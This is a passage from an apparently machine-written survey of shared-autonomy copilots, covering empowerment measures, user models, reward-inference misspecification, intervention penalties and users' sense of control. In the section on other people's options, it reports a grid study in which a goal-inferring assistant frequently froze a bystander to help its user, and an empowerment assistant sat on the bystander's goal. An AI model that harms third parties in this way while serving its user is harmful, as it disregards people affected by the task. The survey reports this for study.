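log₂ Σ C²

Squaring gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. It also means that extra options can do harm, because they give a noisily rational person more ways to choose wrongly. If the intended option is worth 1 and the others 0, the best number of options is about e^β − 1. When β is 2, that is about six options, and the person gets the one they want 60% of the time, compared with 28% if there are 20 options.

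This answers the complaint about useless options, but the measure still treats all goals alike. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could add beliefs about what the person wants, and Du and colleagues propose combining empowerment with goal inference. Either change would require much of the information that empowerment was meant to do without. The case for empowerment is strongest where the assistant changes only the surroundings, because a person can still walk through the right door if a robot wastes time opening too many, while a copilot that shares the controls can stop the person from landing.

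### Other people's options

An assistant that gives its user more options can leave other people with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated grids, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. They counted the grids in which each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random.

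| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two assistants differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the empowerment assistant did less harm to the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop them getting in the user's way. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it had already allowed for the interference.

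Some of the harm came from neglect. In one grid, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box because doing so would not have helped the user. This counts as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. In another grid, the assistant that maximised empowerment moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 grids where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one significantly increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward, and the researchers had no principled way to decide how much weight each person should get.

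Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that gives more weight to people with less power. At one setting of its inequality parameter, no gain to three people who have 1 bit of power each can make up for reducing a fourth person's power from 1 bit to zero. They derive the formula from a list of fairness principles and have not yet tested it with people.

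## What the methods assume about the user's rationality

A command is evidence of what the user wants only if people's aims are connected to the buttons they press. Goal inference makes this connection explicit in a user model. Choosing the high-value action closest to the command also amounts to using a user model, although Reddy and colleagues set out to do without one. How well the rule works depends on how well users fit that model.

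### The user model inside the closest-action rule

Suppose the user always intends one of the actions in the high-value set and is equally likely to intend any of them. Sometimes the user slips and gives a different command. The less similar a command is to the intended action, the rarer the slip, and the decline is exponential:

P(a_h | a_int) ∝ exp(η f(a_int, a_h))

Here *a_int* is the intended action, f is the similarity function, and η is a positive number that is larger for more careful users. Because every high-value action starts with the same probability, Bayes' rule gives

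P(a_int | a_h) ∝ exp(η f(a_int, a_h))

for actions in the high-value set, and zero for all others. This probability is highest where f is highest. The most probable intended action is therefore the high-value action closest to the command, which is the one the copilot executes. Nobody has to estimate η, because it doesn't affect which action comes first.

In the earlier Lunar Lander example with a tolerance of 0.4, the pilot steered left with the main engine off, and three actions passed the value test: (left, on), (off, on) and (right, on). Suppose a command becomes four times as likely with each setting it shares with the action the pilot intended. The pilot's command shares one setting with (left, on) and none with the other two, so the probabilities that the pilot intended each action are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, respectively. The copilot executes (left, on), but there is a one in three chance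 that the pilot intended one of the other two.

The derivation depends on five conditions:

- The intended action is in the high-value set. If a user has a good reason for an action that the values rate poorly, the copilot will treat it as a slip.
- The user is equally likely to intend any high-value action. If pilots in the example intended (off, on) more than four times as often as (left, on), then (off, on) would be the more probable intention, although it is further from the command.
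- Users slip equally often whichever action they intend. With the similarity function for Lunar Lander, this follows from the formula, because every action has three others that share one setting with it and two that share none.
- The function f reflects how people really slip. If pilots often confuse left with right but rarely press the wrong engine key, counting matches gives the wrong answer.
- The high-value set does not depend on the command. Reddy and colleagues' copilot doesn't strictly meet this condition, because the command is one of the inputs to its values. It uses the command once as evidence about which actions are good, and again as evidence about which good action the user intended.

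Noisy rationality assumes that users rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas the slip model assumes that they rarely take actions very different from the one they intended, regardless of the reward lost. Noisy rationality suits a pilot who misjudges which of two similar routes is faster, while the slip model suits one whose finger lands on the neighbouring key, which can happen whether the result is harmless or fatal.

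### When closeness is misleading

The sensor pilot, whose commands only signal where the landing site is, did best with a tolerance of 0. The slip model explains why. The pilot's engine setting is always "off", so that half of the command carries no information, but f gives it as much weight as the steering. With a tolerance of 0, the high-value set contains only the best action, so f has no effect unless there is a tie.

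A better similarity function could make a higher tolerance work for this pilot. With a tolerance of 0.8, the copilot in the earlier example executed (left, off) and let the craft keep falling. If the similarity function f compared only steering, (left, off) and (left, on) would be equally close to the command. If the copilot then broke the tie by value, it would choose (left, on), which slows the fall.

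Reversed controls cause a harder problem. In the earlier example of drone users who confuse the two buttons, the network's learned values after a "right" command are 8.74 for moving left and 7.55 for moving right. Cutting the motors is still worth −10, so the gap between the best and worst actions is 18.74, and moving right falls short of the best action by only 6.4% of that gap. With any tolerance of 0.064 or more, the command passes the value test and the drone flies right, away from the pad the user probably wants.

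The learned values are correct here, but f compares the actions' names, not what the user meant by them. A copilot that used only the values would fly left.

### Random and systematic mistakes

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a 2020 paper on learning rewards from many kinds of human behaviour, gives a justification for noisy rationality that starts from a person who settles for a certain average reward instead of the maximum. Of all the patterns of choice that achieve this average, the noisily rational one is the most random, and the further the average falls below the maximum, the lower β is. The model therefore assumes nothing else about how the person chooses, so it leaves out any pattern in their mistakes that doesn't depend on how much reward they lose.

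Even when mistakes are random, the copilot needs a reasonable value for β. In the earlier two-button example, the correct button is worth 1 more than the wrong one. If the copilot assumes that β is 5, it expects the user to press the correct button with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 0.993. A single "left" then makes it 99.3% confident that the user wants the left goal. But a user whose true β is 1 presses the wrong button 27% of the time, which would leave the copilot almost certain of the wrong goal after one press.

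Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the user makes more presses. The copilot ranks the goal with more presses in its favour first, whatever β it assumes. For a user whose true β is 1, the top-ranked goal is wrong 27% of the time after one press, 18% after three and 6.5% after nine. In the meantime, assuming too high a β makes the copilot overconfident. Whenever the wrong goal is one press ahead, the copilot gives it a probability of 99.3% instead of 73%. This can do harm if the copilot's share of control rises with its confidence.

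Assuming too low a β is usually safer than assuming too high a β. If the true β is 5 and the copilot assumes 1, it needs five presses in a row to reach the 99.3% confidence that one press would justify. The copilot then helps later than it could, but it is less likely to act on a mistake.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that when someone makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulations, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. They also estimated β by asking for feedback five times on each of four tasks with known rewards. For very noisy simulated people, the estimated value worked much better than the common default of 1 and about as well as the true value. The robot in these experiments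 was learning a reward function from demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands, rather than sharing control, where a delay in helping is also a drawback.

The known rewards are necessary because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β cannot be identified without known rewards as a reference. The survey also describes a model in which people are noisily rational 90% of the time and choose completely at random otherwise. In the two-button example with β at 5, this lowers the confidence after one press from 99.3% to 94.4%. However large β is, one press cannot raise the confidence above 95%.

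Assuming a lower β or occasional random choices would not help with a user who has the buttons reversed. Suppose this user presses the wrong button 85% of the time and the copilot assumes that β is 1. After ten presses, the wrong goal will typically be seven presses ahead, and the copilot will give it a probability of 99.9%. More data raises this probability further, and a lower β only slows the rise.

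Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the distinction precise. They consider a program that assumes noisy rationality and has unlimited data on a person who takes every action at least occasionally. The program is guaranteed to infer a reward function with the correct optimal actions if, in every situation, the person's most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones. A user who presses the wrong button 27% of the time meets this condition, but one who presses it 85% of the time does not. If the program also has to rank every policy correctly, it can safely be wrong only about β.

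Skalse and Abate also show that none of the standard user models guarantees the correct optimal actions if the program is wrong about what each action does or how much the person discounts later rewards. This standard is strict because it counts any difference in the optimal actions as a failure. They expect nearly correct assumptions to give similar results, but leave that question to later work. Limiting the possible goals can help. For example, if only one event earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which actions are optimal, so an error in it may do no harm.

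*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated environments to measure how the wrong model of a person affects reward inference. Assuming noisy rationality when people were irrational in some other way harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away for them to consider. A noisily rational person would go there only if the nearby reward were almost as good, so a robot that assumes noisy rationality overestimates the nearby reward. When the robot had the correct model of the person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

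### Users with wrong beliefs about the machine

Systematic mistakes often come from a wrong belief about what each command does. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, call this belief the user's internal dynamics model. People often underestimate inertia, for example, so they may expect a drifting spacecraft to stop when they release the controls. Their commands would be nearly optimal if the machine worked as they think it does.

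To help such a user, the copilot first has to learn what they expect each command to do. An ordinary dynamics model can learn from records of what happened after each command, but sensors can't record what the user expected. Reddy and colleagues therefore record people doing tasks with known rewards and look for the beliefs that would make their commands sensible.

Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, assumes that the user is noisily rational under those beliefs. For each task *i*, it links the user's commands, values and beliefs through three equations:

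P(a_h | s) ∝ exp(Q_i(s, a_h))

Q_i(s, a) = E[R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)]

V_i(s) = log Σ exp(Q_i(s, a))

R_i is the known reward function for the task. The expected value in the second equation is over the next states the user believes will follow, not those that actually follow. V_i is the value of a state to a noisily rational user. It is a smooth version of the maximum, so it is slightly higher than the value of the best action.

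Suppose a person knows that they should land on the left pad but keeps pressing "right". By the first equation, these commands are likely only if the person gives "right" a high value. The reward comes from landing on the left pad, so by the second equation "right" can have a high value only if the person believes that it moves the drone left. The algorithm can therefore infer this reversed understanding of the controls from the commands and the known goal.

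In practice, it adjusts the values and beliefs together to minimise

−Σ log P(a_h | s) + (μ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The first term is small when the recorded commands are likely. In the second term, δ_i is the difference between the two sides of the equation for Q_i, and μ sets the penalty for that difference. A small total therefore means that the beliefs make the commands likely and are consistent with the values.

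With only one task, the algorithm could explain all of the person's commands by inferring that the person thinks every button leads straight to the target. Recording several tasks prevents this, because the algorithm fits separate values for each task but a single set of beliefs for all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs so that each command had to have the effect of some real action. The model could then include a belief that "right" does what "left" really does, but not a belief that "right" teleports the drone.

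The copilot can then assist on a new task without knowing its reward. It works out what the user expects a command to do, and executes the action whose real effect is most similar:

a = argmin D(T_user(s′ | s, a_h) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a))

T_user gives the probabilities the user assigns to each possible next state, and T_real gives the real probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the user with reversed controls presses "right" expecting to go left, the drone goes left. When a user releases the controls expecting a drifting drone to stop, the copilot brakes.

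Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares. One user's four direction buttons were scrambled in the same way everywhere, and another's were scrambled differently from square to square. The algorithm learned the first user's beliefs much more easily. In a continuous task, a simulated user thought that the controls set an object's speed, when they set its acceleration. This user swung back and forth around the target or left the permitted area when acting alone, but tended to go straight to the target with the copilot.

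Twelve people then played 45 episodes of Lunar Lander with the copilot and 45 without it. The landing site's nine possible positions served as the known tasks. To represent the players' beliefs, the researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physics parameters, such as engine power and game speed, and the algorithm learned how much weight to give each setting.

People played as if the game were slower than it was, and they seemed to underestimate gravity. With the copilot, they landed correctly more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also went from 18 to 84 actions per minute, which helped them stabilise the craft. The table shows how much they agreed with five statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

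| Statement | Alone | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The first two rows show that, without the copilot, players felt the game did not do what they intended, even though it executed every command exactly. When the copilot changed their commands, they felt that the game carried out their intentions much better, but their rating for whether it carried out their actions did not change significantly.

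The study gives less evidence that the copilot could model individual players. It assisted each person using a model trained on earlier players. Separate models later trained on each person's own play matched the shared one. Everyone apparently had much the same misconception, and game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters. The copilot therefore mostly made the craft behave as it would in a slower game, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%. A simpler copilot that only slowed the craft down might have helped as much, but the study did not test one.

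The method also works only for simple beliefs. In the continuous tasks, the beliefs had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues say that beliefs with more parameters would require better ways to rule out implausible explanations. They assume that the real dynamics are known and that the user's beliefs do not change.

The copilot does not correct slips. If a user's finger lands on the wrong key, the copilot infers what effect the user believes that key has and produces it. It also has no value test to block a command that would cause a crash. The closest-action rule can correct a slip but not a misunderstanding. A designer could combine the two methods by translating the command first and then choosing the high-value action closest to the translation. Neither of the two papers by Reddy and colleagues tests this combination.

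### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the goal

Reddy and colleagues' algorithm could in principle learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but they found that this usually made it too difficult to learn the user's beliefs correctly. In their grid experiment, a method that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

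Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a person's behaviour rules out no reward function without assumptions about how the person turns rewards into behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

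Suppose a drone user always presses "left" and lands on the left pad. At least four explanations fit:

- The user wants the left pad and steers well.
- The user wants to avoid the left pad and always chooses the worst action for doing so.
- The user has no preference and presses "left" whatever the reward.
- The user's only reward is for pressing "left" at each moment.

All four predict exactly the same commands. More observations don't help, because even an observer who already knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't tell the four apart.

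Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The third and fourth explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. The second is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the reward and the planner's response to it.

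A realistic description of a person would also have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it would probably be more complex than the third and fourth explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. The other results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could give any explanation a short description.

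They conclude that any method for inferring what people want must make assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as rational, and that it can't learn those assumptions from behaviour alone. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

The table shows what each type of copilot adds to the user's commands and the kind of user it could misread as a result.

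| Approach | What it adds | A user it could misread |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | A list of goals and a fixed user model | Someone with reversed controls |
| Learned action values | Scores for the outcomes | Someone who reports a near miss as a success |
| Internal dynamics models | Known goals during training | Someone who was pursuing a different goal during training |
| Diffusion copilots | Recordings of experts | Someone with a goal that experts rarely pursued |
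| Requirements common to all goals | A list of outcomes that nobody wants | Someone practising hard landings |

Scores give the most direct information about what the user wants, but using them still requires an assumption about the user's behaviour, namely that people press the button to report success when they are satisfied. This is a much safer assumption than noisy rationality during a difficult flight, since judging a landing is easier than performing one.

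Even when the user model is correct, several reward functions may fit the user's behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is typical. This ambiguity often doesn't matter in shared autonomy, because the copilot only has to choose the right action.

### How much an imperfect user model matters

No realistic user model will be completely correct, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in what the copilot infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a discouraging and an encouraging answer.

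The discouraging result applies to any task with continuous actions. However small the allowed difference between the assumed model and the user's true behaviour, the inferred reward is badly wrong for some possible user. The squared error in the reward's parameters, such as the position of a landing pad, can exceed half of its largest possible value. This can happen even if every recorded action is the one the user was most likely to take.

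To prove this, Hong and colleagues construct a user who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the recordings. For example, the user might be unusually likely to set a joystick to 0.5132 but not to 0.5131 or 0.5133. The result rules out a universal guarantee, but real people are unlikely to behave like this, so it doesn't show that ordinary errors are dangerous.

The encouraging result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the reward for an option rises, a person who already prefers that option won't switch to another one. If θ is the true set of reward parameters and θ̃ is the inferred one, then

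E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) E[D(true user ‖ assumed user)]

Here D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the user encounters, and *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the user model halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward. The condition seems natural, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

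They then apply this to users with wrong internal dynamics models. If the user's beliefs about the next state differ from the assumed ones by at most Δ in total probability, the divergence D is at most

2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. The limit grows in proportion to Δ, but it can be very loose. With six actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a Δ of only 0.01, it is 12. A divergence of 12 would mean that the model typically underestimates the probability of the user's actions by a factor of about 160,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises to 1,200. The formula shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but it doesn't show that a 1% error in the model is harmless.

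The experiments are more reassuring. In one version of Lunar Lander, a program inferred the landing pad's position from the flights of simulated pilots who were wrong about the engines' power. Small errors in the user model led to small errors in the inferred position.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people and trained a network to imitate them. People generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off to one side. A copilot that assumed skilled flying could easily infer that they wanted to land closer to the middle. As the researchers gradually changed the assumed user from a nearly perfect player to the network that imitated people, the error in the inferred position fell. They found no sign that a small error in the user model could cause a very large error in the inferred position.

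This test covers only one path from a wrong model to a correct one, and every model on that path mixes the same two players. A designer could make other kinds of errors when trying to improve a user model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) takes a more general approach and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the errors that a wide class of user models, including the three most common, can tolerate.

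### Detecting that no known goal fits

A copilot can also check whether its user model explains what the user is doing. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) do this by estimating β separately for each known goal. They call β "situational confidence" and treat it as a measure of how well the goal explains the user's movements, rather than as a fixed trait of the user.

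The estimate uses the detour from Dragan and Srinivasa's shortcut for goal inference, which is the extra cost of the user's route compared with the best one. For each goal, the estimate is

β̂ = tk / (2(λ + detour))

where *t* is the number of time steps so far, *k* is the number of controls, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate from becoming too large. Dividing the detour by time matters because even a good user makes more small errors the longer they steer.

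The copilot then blends its own action for the most likely goal with the command, using the weight

w = 1 − min(1, 1/β̂)

Suppose a user has steered with three controls for 20 steps and λ is 1. If the detour for the most likely goal is 9, β̂ is 3 and the copilot's share is two thirds. If the detour is 59, β̂ is 0.5 and the user has full control.

Zurek and colleagues compared situational confidence with ordinary goal probabilities on a path toward a goal that was not on the list. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, which would have given the copilot full control. Situational confidence stayed low for every listed goal, so using it would have left the user in full control.

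When confidence is low for every goal, the copilot can request demonstrations, infer a cost function from them, and add the new goal to its list. Eleven people tried this with a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The first was to reach a goal that the copilot knew. The other two, reaching a different goal and pouring out a cup, were new to the copilot.

With the known goal, Zurek and colleagues' copilot did about as well as ordinary blending and significantly better than no assistance. On the new tasks, people using ordinary blending made larger errors and pressed more keys, because blending pulled them toward a goal they didn't want. The copilot did about as well as no assistance on these tasks, as intended. After five demonstrations of each task, it reduced the effort required for both and made the pouring movements more efficient.

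Ordinary blending produced the most efficient movements in the pouring task because it forced people smoothly to the wrong place and prevented them from pouring. Measuring only the smoothness or efficiency of movements could therefore make this kind of interference look like help.

The check can fail in two ways. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very clumsy user with a known goal can look like a user with a new one, because both produce large detours. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since the copilot can detect that the movements don't fit a known goal, but not whether the user is steering badly or has a goal missing from the list. The check also fails when a user's mistakes happen to fit another known goal. If someone with reversed controls flies straight toward the wrong pad, their path shows no detour for that pad, so the copilot would infer with high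 confidence that it is their goal and help them get there.

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) reverses the usual problem by assuming that the goal is known and inferring how the person reasons about the robot. The method builds a set of possible users in steps, starting with one who steers as if the robot were not there. It works out the robot's best response to that user, then a more sophisticated user's best response to that robot, and so on. As the person steers, the robot compares the actual movement with the movement each possible user would have caused. It gives more weight to recent evidence because people may change how they steer.

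The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all these possible users. In simulations of a stabilisation task and a two-dimensional robot arm, with no human participants, the estimated probabilities moved closer to the true ones over time. The robot's total cost was lower than when it responded only to the most likely user or averaged its stored responses.

This could help with a problem in Javdani and colleagues' study, where the copilot assumed that people steered as if they had no help, although some had learned to rely on the copilot. But Ascencio Trejo and colleagues' robot can recognise only the kinds of users in its set, and it still divides all the probability among them when none resembles the person at the controls.

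## How often to intervene and how users respond

People steer a machine by watching what each command does and adjusting the next one. Reddy and colleagues call this the user's feedback control loop. Preserving it is one of their main reasons for keeping the executed action close to the command, because later commands may carry less information about the goal if a copilot often ignores the user.

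Suppose users choosing between two landing pads press the correct button 85% of the time, but a copilot keeps overriding them. Half of them conclude the buttons are reversed and start pressing the wrong one 85% of the time. Across all users, the correct button now gets 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 50% of the presses, so a press is no longer evidence for either pad. A copilot trained before the change would still treat it as strong evidence.

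Reddy and colleagues support the claim that people need this feedback by citing *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), which is about training robots rather than sharing control with them. Ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a group, using two methods. In one, they steered the robot themselves. In the other, they watched the robot's own attempts and then gave the command it should have used at each moment, without seeing what that command would have done. With 60 recordings, the robots that learned from steering succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those that learned from corrections.

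People apparently found it hard to give good commands without seeing their effects. But the robot's own attempts also put it in awkward positions that needed more complicated corrections, which could explain part of the difference. No copilot overrode people's commands as they steered, so Dragan and Srinivasa's study is more relevant. In that study, people moved less precisely when the copilot took over aggressively.

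Simulated pilots can't show whether frequent overriding confuses users. The sensor pilot did best when the copilot made no attempt to stay close to its commands, but this pilot follows a fixed rule, so overriding can't confuse it. A better reason to doubt that overriding confuses users is the study in which Reddy and colleagues' copilot changed players' commands to produce the effects the players expected. The players gave more commands per minute and felt that the game carried out their intentions better. Users may therefore need to see the result they expected more than the exact action they commanded. If so, a copilot could change many commands without breaking the feedback loop.

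### Budgets and penalties

With the closest-action rule, designers set the tolerance α and then find out how often the copilot intervenes. Tan and colleagues limit the number of interventions directly and compare three ways of doing so.

The first is a budget of *b* interventions per episode. The copilot observes how many it has left, so it can learn to save some for the landing. When none are left, the machine executes every command unchanged, and in training the copilot pays a penalty λ if it still tries to intervene:

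R_budget = R − λ if b = 0 and a ≠ a_h; otherwise R_budget = R

where *a* is the action the copilot chooses. The second method has no budget and charges the penalty for every intervention:

R_penalty = R − λI

where I is 1 if *a* differs from the command and 0 if it doesn't. The copilot then intervenes only when it expects to gain more than the penalty. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which reaching the goal earns 10 and stepping into water costs 10. With a high penalty, the copilot intervened only to keep the player out of the water. As they lowered the penalty, it also began to guide the player to the goal.

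The third method adjusts the penalty during training to meet a target intervention rate *c*:

max over copilots, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[Σ (r + λ(c − I))]

After each step, the program changes λ by

λ ← λ − ν(c − I)

where ν is a small step size. If the target is 0.1, each intervention raises the penalty by 0.9ν and each unchanged command lowers it by 0.1ν. The two effects balance when the copilot intervenes in one step out of ten. Schaff and Walter use the same technique the other way round, setting a minimum reward and making the smallest corrections that achieve it.

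Tan and colleagues compared these methods with the closest-action rule in Lunar Lander and in the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, where the player has to run and jump to reach a flag. For each setting, they trained ten copilots and tested each for 100 episodes.

The fixed penalty achieved the highest rewards with the fewest interventions, and beat the closest-action rule in almost every case. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it achieved nearly optimal rewards with an intervention rate of 21%. The pilot in Tan and colleagues' Lunar Lander tests picked a random action 25% of the time. At that rate, a pilot choosing among the 12 actions in *Super Mario Bros.* would depart from its intended action in about 23% of steps, so the copilot may have done little more than correct the pilot's random errors.

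The budget did about as well as the closest-action rule with most pilots but very badly with the laggy pilot, whose flights last much longer. A budget of 100 interventions lets the copilot intervene in 40% of the steps in a 250-step flight but only 10% in a 1,000-step flight.

The adjustable penalty earned high rewards, but the copilot intervened often even when the target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Tan and colleagues say that a target of 0.1 lets users specify that they don't want to lose control more than 10% of the time, but their own results show that the copilot can't be relied on to stay within that limit. The fixed penalty has a different drawback: its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all the rewards by 10, a penalty of 5 becomes a tenth as important, whereas α would not need to change.

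All the users in these tests were simulated. Tan and colleagues also assume that the user's next command depends only on the machine's new state, not on whether the copilot overrode the previous command. This assumption rules out the feedback-loop problem. The experiments show that a copilot can achieve good results with fewer interventions, but they don't show that people would steer better or be happier as a result.

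### Counting changes or measuring their size

A penalty per intervention is the same for a slight adjustment as for a complete reversal, so once the copilot has decided to intervene, the penalty gives it no reason to stay close to the command. The next table applies two penalties to the earlier Lunar Lander example, where the pilot commands (left, off). It omits two actions that neither penalty would favour.

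| Action | Value | Value minus 5 for any change | Value minus 2 × (number of settings changed)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (left, off), the command | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (left, on) | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| (off, on) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| (right, on) | 7 | 2 | −1 |

With the penalty per intervention, the copilot chooses (off, on) and overrides both of the pilot's settings. With the penalty based on the intervention's size, it chooses (left, on), which keeps the pilot's turn.

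People seem to care about how large each intervention is. In Oh and colleagues' racing study, drivers felt more in control with the filter that made smaller but more frequent changes. A limit on the number of interventions would have favoured the other filter.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measure size by the angle between the command and the executed action:

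θ = arctan2(‖a × a_h‖, a · a_h)

Suppose the copilot's proposed movement is at right angles to the user's command and has the same speed. The executed movement is 18 degrees away from the command when the copilot's blending weight *w* is 0.25, 45 degrees away when *w* is 0.5, and 72 degrees away when *w* is 0.75. The intervention rate would be 100% in all three cases.

Collier and colleagues suggest using this angle to estimate part of the user's sense of agency, the feeling that one's actions can cause changes in the world. According to one theory, the comparator model, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and their sense of agency falls when they notice a difference. In the study, ratings of agency were lower when the angle was larger. But the measure assumes that people expect the robot to move exactly as commanded. If a player misunderstands the controls,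 a large angle might bring the result closer to what they expected.

### When performance and felt control diverge

The ratings came from 24 people who used a joystick to move a robot arm toward objects. The copilot was given the goal, so it could not annoy users by guessing wrong. Its blending weight *w* was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and affected only the arm's direction. Users controlled the speed, and the arm moved only while they pushed the joystick.

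After the trials, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." As *w* rose, their ratings fell and the arm's path became shorter. Across all trials, a higher sense of agency went with a longer path (correlation 0.52). But some trials with a high *w* had both a nearly ideal path and an agency rating above neutral.

Participants could then set *w* themselves with a dial. The setting averaged about 0.5 in 54% of the 192 trials, about 1 (full assistance) in 20%, and 0 (no assistance) in 5%. The dial started at 0.5 every time, and participants left it alone during the task in two thirds of trials, so the middle setting's popularity may not reflect a preference for it. But they chose full assistance about four times as often as none, even though it had reduced their sense of agency, so at least some of them were willing to give up control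 for an easier task.

Collier and colleagues also describe earlier research that found the opposite preference. People with spinal cord injuries used much less effort with a fully autonomous robot arm, but after three weeks they were more satisfied with manual control. Collier and colleagues drew their own participants from a general pool and warn against applying their results directly to disabled users, whose sense of agency may differ.

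More help does not always make users feel less in control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people control two robot arms remotely. One group had no assistance. The second had a copilot that used rules based on the geometry of the task to decide when to help. The third had a copilot that helped when a program judged from the user's face, pulse and movements that they had been frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for at least a second. The ratings in the table are out of 10.

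| | No assistance | Help based on geometry | Help based on emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall feeling of control | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Feeling of mastering the task | 6.1 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Mental workload in the first task | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Average completion of the test-tube task | 53% | 57% | 40% |

The group that received help based on emotion felt most in control but completed the least of the test-tube task, the hardest of the three tasks. It was also slightly less satisfied than the group that received help based on geometry.

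These differences could be due to chance, since each group had only ten people and there were no significance tests on the ratings. Well-timed help is unlikely to explain the higher ratings, because the program chose among seven emotional states and identified the user's correctly only 26% of the time.

These results may differ from Collier and colleagues' because the copilots shared control differently. Collier and colleagues' copilot altered the direction of every movement, whereas Liang and colleagues' took over one arm for a complete reach and then handed it back. Ratings of how well the arms responded to steering hardly differed between the groups, ranging from 6.3 to 6.6. People can apparently feel more in control of a task without feeling more in control of each movement. Similarly, players in McMahan and colleagues' study felt more in control when the copilot replaced only some of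 their commands.

Some of Liang's participants concentrated so hard on the camera image that they missed the messages that assistance had begun, and had minor conflicts with the robot over control. This suggests that a copilot needs to keep users aware of what it is doing as well as intervene at the right time.

### Motion that reveals the inferred goal

When a robot arm heads toward two objects that are close together, the user can't tell which one it has chosen, and so doesn't know whether to let go of the joystick or correct the arm. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the arm move in a way that makes its guess obvious.

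Their copilot applies the user model to its own actions. If *g** is the goal it considers most likely, the legibility of an action is

L(a) = log P(a | s, g*) − max log P(a | s, g)

where the maximum covers all the other goals. The score is high when a user would be much more likely to take this action for *g** than for any alternative. The copilot multiplies the score by a weight, subtracts the distance that would remain to *g**, and chooses the action with the highest total.

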